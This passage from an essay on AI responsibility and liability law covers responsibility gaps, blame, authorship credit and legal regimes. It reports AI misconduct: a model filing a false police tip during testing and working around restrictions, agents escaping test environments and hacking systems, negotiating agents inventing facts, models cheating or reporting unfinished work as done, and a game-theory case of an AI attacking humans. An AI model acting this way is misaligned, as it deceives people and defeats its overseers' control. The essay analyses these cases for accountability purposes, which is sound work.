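Critics of the argument mostly deny that people lack control. Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues that human choices, not the complexity of the technology, determine whether there is a responsibility gap. People decide whether to release a machine that nobody fully understands, and on what terms. Bryson points out that people in banks and governments also learn and act independently, and that their brains are harder to inspect than software. Yet societies have for centuries held these institutions to account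 by keeping records of who did what and why. She thinks either the manufacturer or the owner of an AI system must answer for the damage it does.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich challenged the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He suggested more generally that people can be responsible for what happens under their command. For example, an officer decides whether to send her soldiers into a village, even though she does not aim their rifles.

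Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think the word "autonomous" causes part of the confusion. Engineers use it for a system that can act without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. When a company blames a failure on its system's autonomy, it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani also write that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's", because no single person controls the whole chain of causes. But each person who controlled part of the chain can answer for that part.

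These replies show that people choose to take a risk, but taking a reasonable risk is not wrong. Suppose the delivery company tests its agent for months and adds every sensible safeguard. A customer's violent ex-husband then writes in, convincingly pretending to be her brother, and the agent gives him her new address. He is to blame for the deception, but it is hard to say who is to blame for the disclosure. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks believers in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. If everyone at the company took proper care, perhaps the disclosure was just an accident, like the failure of a well-maintained brake.

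Someone who sees the agent as a tool can accept the comparison with a brake and treat the disclosure of the address as an accident, but someone who thinks the agent intended it may see a wrong that nobody answers for. This gap in responsibility is therefore most troubling for people who credit machines with intentions but not with a stake, because an agent that intended nothing did no wrong, and one that could suffer could be punished.

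Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to hold machines accountable without blaming them. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they called an agent accountable if it is a source of good or harm, and kept the word "responsible" for agents with the right mental states. Dogs that find people buried in snow are a source of good, although to the dogs it is only a game. Floridi and Sanders thought people could respond to a harmful program by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup.

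This is sensible, but it covers much less than accountability usually does. Deleting the agent would not explain the disclosure to the customer or pay for her to move house. DeBardeleben would call the deletion a change to the company's equipment, not a sanction. But the company can still give her an explanation and compensation, even if no one was at fault.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on the wrong person, as Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the system's reputation.

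One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor melted. Much of the blame fell on them, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

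In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Bryson wrote later that year that after every death caused by a driverless car, the public had learned within a week what the car detected and why it acted as it did, and that the companies that built such cars are held to account. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and cut the number of people watching from two to one.

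A person put in charge of a machine may not be able to control it. If the delivery agent changes 40 orders a minute and a clerk has to approve each change, she can do little more than approve them all. To control the agent, she would need time to look at each order, enough information to notice a mistake, and the authority to stop the agent without getting into trouble. Medsker and Virmani add that many systems sold as autonomous rely on data annotators, content moderators and junior staff whose work outsiders rarely see, and that this can leave those workers exposed when something goes wrong.

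### Dividing responsibility

A fairer approach is to ask what each party could have foreseen and what it could have changed. Suppose that the clerk tells the agent to clear every open order by six o'clock. The agent marks the woman's boiler pump as delivered while it is still on a shelf at the depot. Responsibility might then divide like this:

| | Could foresee | Could change | Should answer for |
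|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: the company that trained the model | That the model sometimes reports unfinished work as finished | Training, tests and warnings to customers | Faults that it could have found, and did not fix or disclose |
| Deployer: the delivery company | That a false report would leave a customer without her parcel | The agent's permissions and the checks on its work | Letting the agent close orders without proof of delivery |
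| User: the clerk | That a tight deadline might cause mistakes | The instruction, and perhaps whether to check the results | Not much, unless somebody had warned her about false reports |

Foreseeing the kind of harm is normally enough for blame. A builder who leaves a ladder unsecured is responsible if it falls on someone, even though he could not have known whom it would hit. This is a reply to Matthias, who might say that nobody had the foresight that blame requires, because nobody could have predicted that the agent would make this mistake with this pump.

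The division of responsibility also depends on what the parties tell one another. If the designer warns the delivery company about false reports, the company has to guard against them. If the designer knows about them and says nothing, more of the responsibility stays with the designer. Ignorance does not excuse a designer that never looked for such faults, because it could have found them.

More than one party can be fully to blame for the same loss, although the compensation they pay between them has to equal that loss. If two walkers each leave one of a farm's two gates open and a bull gets out, both may be fully to blame, but the neighbour whose vegetables it tramples is paid for them only once. The designer's fault is therefore no defence for the delivery company, although it may reduce what the company has to pay.

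This approach works less well when dozens of people each make a small and reasonable contribution to a harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". One solution, borrowed from the judge's case, is to create an office and name someone in advance who must explain whatever the agent does. That person need not have caused or foreseen the harm. But to avoid becoming another crumple zone, they would need the power to restrict the agent or switch it off.

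### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was in an automated test that required it to invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

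The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its test records on 28 September and stopped the test that day. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while the company gives the date as 8 October.

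Anthropic, rather than Claude, explained Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic thought that when Claude sent a form that could mislead the police, it was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though Anthropic said its view might change. This view fits Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. If the police were going to be misled anyway, Claude would still have had a task to complete, so misleading them was probably not its reason for sending the form.

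Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. This general explanation fits the tip less well, because the instructions allowed the model to submit forms, so there seems to have been no restriction to work around. The failure lay at least partly with whoever decided what the instructions should forbid.

The police criticised the company, not the model. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the complaint as one about how long the company took to report the incident. But Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so most of the delay came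 from not checking the records. As Bryson would expect, the records made an explanation possible, but somebody had to read them first.

Another nine days passed before Anthropic told the police. The company said it did so as soon as it had finished its technical review. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that the company already knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down. The objection is reasonable because a short warning would have let the police find and remove the tip while the review continued.

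The false tip caused little harm that needed compensation, because it never led to an investigation. The public criticism was a mild sanction for a company that cares about its reputation. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and said it was changing its training. These measures may prevent another false tip, but they do not penalise Claude.

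Responsibility is unusually easy to assign in this case because Anthropic was the designer, deployer and user. The company could have foreseen that a model inventing tasks on random websites would eventually reach one where a made-up answer could do harm, and it could have blocked the model from submitting forms. Responsibility would have been harder to divide if a small web design firm had used Claude to test contact forms. The firm would have chosen the websites and written the instructions, while Anthropic would have known more about how the model behaves when it has a task to finish.

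### Who gets the credit

Similar questions arise when a machine does something admirable. AI systems now produce striking results in mathematics, and it is not obvious who should count as the author. If Claude finds a proof, a journal could name Claude, Anthropic or the mathematician who typed the request. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for action on the challenges AI poses to mathematics research.

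Whether to name Claude or Anthropic as the author depends partly on what an author's name is for. Readers use it to find out who produced a work and who will answer for it. Naming Claude would accurately record where the proof came from, but it would give readers nobody to hold to account if the proof turned out to be wrong. Claude may be able to explain the proof better than anyone at Anthropic, but it cannot promise to deal with objections next year. Anthropic can make that promise, although naming it as the author would not show who or what had the ideas.

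Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI systems cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock holds that scientists who use these systems have to oversee them, disclose what the systems did, and answer questions about the research. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, also holds that an author is someone who can answer for a text. Bjerre discusses the Danish entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who used AI while writing his autobiography. Denmark's culture minister concluded that Thorborg had not written the book himself. On Bjerre's account, he could still be its author if he understands what it says and can defend it.

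Bjerre also cites a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians, in which a second opinion from AI raised the accuracy of their diagnoses from 75 to 82 per cent while the doctors kept responsibility. But those doctors could judge the advice they received. A mathematician who types one request and cannot follow the resulting proof is less able to judge it than the doctors were to judge the advice, or than Thorborg was to judge the story of his own life. If nobody else can follow the proof either, it may have no author in Bjerre's sense, which would leave a gap in credit much like the gap in blame.

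Mathematics can partly avoid this problem because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Readers can then trust the proof without trusting whoever produced it. They may still need a person to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim and to explain why the result matters.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use a language model may deserve little credit for good results but full blame for bad ones. Credit usually depends on skill and effort, while carelessness can be enough for blame. So the mathematician who typed one request deserves little praise for a correct proof, but she would be at fault if she published a false one without having anyone check it.

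As with sanctions, a stake matters when credit works as a reward. Mathematicians need credit to get jobs and funding. Naming Claude as an author has no obvious benefit for Claude, but it might weaken a young mathematician's case for a job. The mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. This gives journals a reason to record accurately what an AI system did, even if the system has no use for a reward.

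A paper could record that Claude found the proof and separately name a guarantor, the term some medical journals use for a contributor who takes responsibility for the whole work. The guarantor would have to understand the proof well enough to answer questions about it, but would not need to have had the idea. Finding a guarantor may become harder as AI systems produce more and longer proofs.

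## How does the law assign liability when the acting system has no intentions?

Suppose a salesman at the delivery company tells a buyer that one of its old vans has never been in a crash, although he has read the repair record and knows that it has. He has committed the civil wrong of deceit, which requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. The company is normally liable too. If a language model agent makes the same statement, no person at the company has lied. The company could argue that there was no deceit, and that replacing the salesman with an agent therefore removed its liability.

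Many legal rules are hard to apply to a system without intentions because they depend on mens rea, the state of mind that the law requires for liability. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, ranks four levels of it. People act purposely if they are trying to bring about a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. They act recklessly if they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligently if they should have been aware of it. In Bratman's example of two pilots, Terror Bomber kills the children purposely and Strategic Bomber kills them knowingly. Only negligence doesn't depend on what was actually in someone's mind, and it isn't enough for most serious crimes.

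### Two ways to do without an intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do. They think the law should focus on the risks people create by designing and using these programs, and they propose two ways to do this.

One approach is to ascribe an intention to the program. The law already treats people who know that their actions are substantially certain to cause harm as if they had wanted that harm. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If an AI sales agent falsely writes that a van has never crashed, the buyer will probably believe it, so under this rule a court would treat the agent as having meant to mislead him.

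The other is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already demands more, they would keep the higher standard. A company that used a program to manage its clients' savings would owe them the same very high level of care as a human adviser would.

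The two strategies, which Ayres and Balkin call mirror images, can produce different results. If liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care, a company that tested its sales agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect false statements would owe the buyer nothing. If a court instead ascribes an intention to the agent, the company pays however careful it was, as it would for a dishonest salesman. Ascribing an intention fits better with Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

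### An invented criminal record

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a person, A, who asks a language model to list the crimes of another person, B. The model lists crimes, with dates, that never happened. If B is a public figure, American law requires B to prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever published the statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model as a product that may have a defective design, and ask what each person or company involved should have done.

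The model's maker would have to choose the training text carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out and keep the system up to date. The maker would also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. It should expect some people to misuse the model to harm others.

The deployer may be a different company that adjusts the model or offers it to the public, and its duties would depend on its role. For example, a firm that sold the model for checking job applicants would have good reason to expect questions about criminal records, and would find it hard to claim it had never considered that the model might produce false ones.

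The prompter, A, is a person with intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies if A passes the list on. If A worded the request to obtain damaging material whether or not it was true, Ayres and Balkin would count that as actual malice. Otherwise, A should check the list before publishing it, because a reasonable person knows that models generate false statements. Ayres and Balkin accept that this duty might weaken if errors became rare enough for users to rely on the answers.

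Ayres and Balkin argue that it is fair to apply a lower threshold to software than to people, because mental-state requirements exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of their effect, partly because people who fear punishment for innocent remarks will say less. Software has no such freedom to lose, but the companies behind it may still become cautious. A developer that has to pay for careless errors about politicians might train its model not to discuss politicians, and its users would lose true answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because people want to listen. But the actual malice rule also protects honest mistakes, and the public benefits when journalists are not too afraid of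 making them.

Even under an objective standard, which asks only about reasonable care, the subject of a false accusation may recover no damages. The radio host Mark Walters, for example, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice.

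### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay describe legal intent as a tool that courts use to decide which promises count, who deserves blame and which risks need closer attention. They think it was never simply a report of what was in someone's mind, so a system without intentions is less of a problem for the law than it seems.

In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, Zehmer signed a note agreeing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes also allow computer programs to make contracts that no person has looked at, and the decision to use the program supplies the necessary intent. Companies have no minds, yet courts have convicted them of crimes since the early twentieth century by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company.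 Some courts have even combined what several employees knew separately.

Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct similarly. If the delivery company authorised its agent to sell vans, and the buyer reasonably relied on the agent's written statement, it counts as the company's own. Giving the agent more freedom makes the company more responsible, because an employer who delegates a decision normally accepts the risk of how the agent will make it.

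Another experiment tested whether AI agents make false statements without being told to. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, one trying to keep the price down and the other trying to raise it. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents regularly invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. This is evidence that a company can foresee false statements when it tells an agent to get the best possible deal.

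Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat a machine's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, whether it persists despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system's conduct might count as intentional for one legal purpose and not another. But the list gives judges little help when the factors conflict, because the factors have no assigned weights.

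Gervais and Nay place liability on a human being or a company, and give the machine no right to own property or bring a lawsuit. This is their answer to the possible objection that their method makes the machine a legal person in all but name. The method is closer to how the law handles harm done by a dog, for which the owner may be liable, than harm done by the owner's adult son, who is liable himself.

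### Where the results differ

The two approaches would usually make the same company pay. They differ most in criminal law and in cases where the company was careful. The table applies both to the van, using Ayres and Balkin's objective standard rather than their alternative of ascribing an intention to the agent.

| What the company did | Ayres and Balkin: reasonable care | Gervais and Nay: the buyer's claim | Gervais and Nay: prosecution |
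|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the agent well and found no false statements | Not liable | Liable if the agent acted within its authority | No guilty mind |
| Never considered that the agent might make false statements | Liable if a reasonable company would have | Liable on the same condition | Probably no guilty mind |
| Knew that the agent often made false statements and used it anyway | Liable | Liable on the same condition | Possibly reckless |

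Ayres and Balkin name criminal law as an area where requiring an intention causes problems, but the two applications they develop, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil. If courts extended Ayres and Balkin's objective standard to every crime, they could convict a merely careless company of an offence that a person can commit only knowingly. That would be a large change, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a penalty.

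Gervais and Nay want to keep the requirement of a guilty mind and look for it in the people who decided to use the machine. Those people may be reckless if they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a manager who refused to let anyone test the sales agent, for fear of what they might find, could be as liable as one who had read the results. Gervais and Nay's experiment on persistence shows that this kind of testing is practical.

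Recklessness would still not be enough for offences that require an intention to deceive. Gervais and Nay therefore suggest carefully limited endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a serious risk even if nobody is hurt, as drink-driving laws do. They think criminal law should remain a last resort. This seems right for the van, since the buyer mainly needs his money back. That position is less comforting when an agent causes a death and everyone involved was careless but not reckless.

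Both approaches also require courts to trace harm to somebody's conduct. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that human and machine contributions can become too entangled for courts to separate. They would use strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, or no-fault schemes for particular industries. Gervais and Nay also see a place for compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds. Victims would then get paid without years of argument over who should have foreseen the harm, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless insurers charged the careless ones higher premiums.

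### What the rules now say

California has barred one version of the delivery company's excuse. AB 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts connects this with the old IBM slide about computers and accountability, reasoning that the people behind a decision must answer for it if a computer cannot.

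The law stops defendants from arguing that the AI agent acted by itself, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that learning systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, which leaves defendants a good deal of room to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument at least gives the court a reason to examine what the company knew and tested.

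The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, regardless of fault. The law blog Inside Privacy lists AI and other software among the newly covered products, and psychological harm among the newly covered losses. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Products put on the market before that date remain under the old rules, which date from 1985, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

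An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though courts can make this easier in technically complex cases. EUbusiness says the victim will always be able to claim from a business within the EU. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their makers.

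The directive also does not cover every loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. If a defective AI heating controller let the house freeze and the baby fell ill, the family could claim without proving that anyone was careless. A buyer who paid too much for a crashed van would have to rely on ordinary national contract or fault law.

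The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Some politicians want to bring such rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed the debate, including over harm that systems cause during testing, before they go on sale. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist allies of the Commission's president are divided on the issue. One Green member of the European Parliament compared AI with other consumer goods: "If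 a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

Several American states have ruled out holding an AI system itself liable by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to things such as animals and rivers. An AI system can still act through an existing legal person. Gervais and Nay point out that, in several states, one can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company can own money and plaintiffs can sue it for damages, although the system making its decisions is not a legal person.

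### A chatbot in court

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how far a court could assess liability for a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI and withdrawn from people around him. He killed himself in 2024. His mother sued the company for negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product, alleging that the chatbot had failed to direct him to effective help when he wrote about suicide.

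In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and she let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The court could therefore consider whether the company should have checked users' ages or better protected a child in distress, without asking whether the chatbot wanted to hurt the boy.

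Gervais and Nay think the case shows that courts can deal with harmful AI behaviour without making AI a legal person. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from it. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

Regulators can also investigate companies without waiting for an injured person to sue. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it was investigating both companies. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it generally does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

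According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined if they break its rules intentionally or negligently. The fines therefore depend on the provider's state of mind, and the Commission does not have to decide what the agents were trying to do. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it has a research exemption.

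### Giving a machine something to lose

An alternative is to let the machine own property and make it pay for the damage it causes. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality.

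Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied to the 2017 proposal in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They warned of the risk of shell companies, which Bryson raised again in 2018, and that victims might win in court but find that the robot could not pay. This has happened with other artificial persons. A group of governments set up the International Tin Council to keep the price of tin stable, and in 1985 it ran out of money with enormous debts. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors could not recover the debts from the governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

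A legislature could require every electronic person to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance so that victims are paid. But it could impose the same requirement on the manufacturer, and victims would then receive just as much without the robot being a legal person.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have a different reason for giving AI systems assets. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue could give a powerful system with goals unlike ours a reason to keep the peace. A small calculation shows the idea. Suppose that people and the system can each attack the other or hold back, with these results:

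| | System holds back | System attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3 each | People 0, system 4 |
| People attack | People 4, system 0 | 1 each |

Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both sides attack and each gets 1. If they can also trade, and peaceful trade is worth another 2 to each, then each gets 5 when both hold back, and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein rely on long-term trade, which gives each side more to lose by ending it.

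This argument assumes that the system has goals that property can serve, but not that it feels anything. The argument is weaker if the system can soon make everything it wants for itself, because trade with people would then be worth little to it. Property could also pay for computers or weapons that make an attack more likely to succeed. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore want to know how powerful the system is before letting it own property.

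Salib and Goldstein later joined Yonathan Arbel in proposing a company-like body to address a more ordinary problem, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarises as "Which AI did it?" A delivery agent may run as 500 copies in the morning and none by the evening, leaving a customer with a complaint no lasting entity to sue. A registered body with a human owner and its own assets would still exist the next day. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel also expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since AIs with other goals would spend the body's money differently. The body might then behave consistently enough for penalties to influence it.

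Shruti Rajagopalan (2026) argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge.

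Rajagopalan compares agents built and run by one company, agents built by one known company and run by another, and agents that nobody can trace to a builder or operator. She tests five kinds of liability, from negligence to strict liability, and finds that all of them fail in the third case because no responsible party can be found. Treating the agent as a legal person would let a court name it as a defendant, but the court would still have no representative to summon, no money to collect and no way to stop the agent.

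Her alternative is based on the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, identification and verification, someone with the means to pay for damage, records covering their whole period of use, and a way for authorities to suspend them. But an unregistered agent can be much harder to find than an unregistered aeroplane. The scheme would work best if banks and websites refused to deal with agents without valid registration, as airports can refuse a plane.

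### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights or property. Babies have rights but no duties, and the paper argues that the reverse is not contradictory either. It also compares AI agents to a knife. We blame the attacker for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, the paper argues, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

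O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about agents they call "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and obey the law only when doing so is to their advantage. Liability gives a henchman a reason to avoid getting caught, much as the delivery robot had a reason to hide from patrols. Liability is an especially weak safeguard in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued. They therefore want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Before a government could use an agent in sensitive work, somebody would have to demonstrate that it follows the law.

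Giving an AI agent a duty not to deceive would also have a legal advantage. An employer's automatic liability for an employee normally depends on the employee having done something wrong. If the agent has no duties, it is hard to say that it has breached one, and the van buyer's claim faces the original problem again. With the duty in place, deceiving the buyer would be a breach, and the company would still pay.

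Unlike Ayres and Balkin, O'Keefe and his co-authors doubt that missing mental states are a serious obstacle. They think an intention may consist largely of a disposition to promote some result, which a machine could have. Courts already use evidence to infer what people know, and could do the same for an AI agent. If the agent had just processed the van's repair record, a court could say that the agent knew about the crash. The agent's written reasoning might provide further, if less reliable, evidence. For AI agents, legislators could also write separate offences that have no mental element and depend only on whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

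Designing an agent to follow the law is harder than declaring that it must, since general reminders to be honest did little to stop most models in the die-rolling experiments from cheating. An agent also has to work out what the law requires. An invented budget limit may be a lawful bluff in one negotiation and fraud in another, while a false statement about a crash is much easier to condemn. O'Keefe and his co-authors would start with basic criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than expect perfect obedience to every law, and they suggest that agents could consult human lawyers in hard cases.
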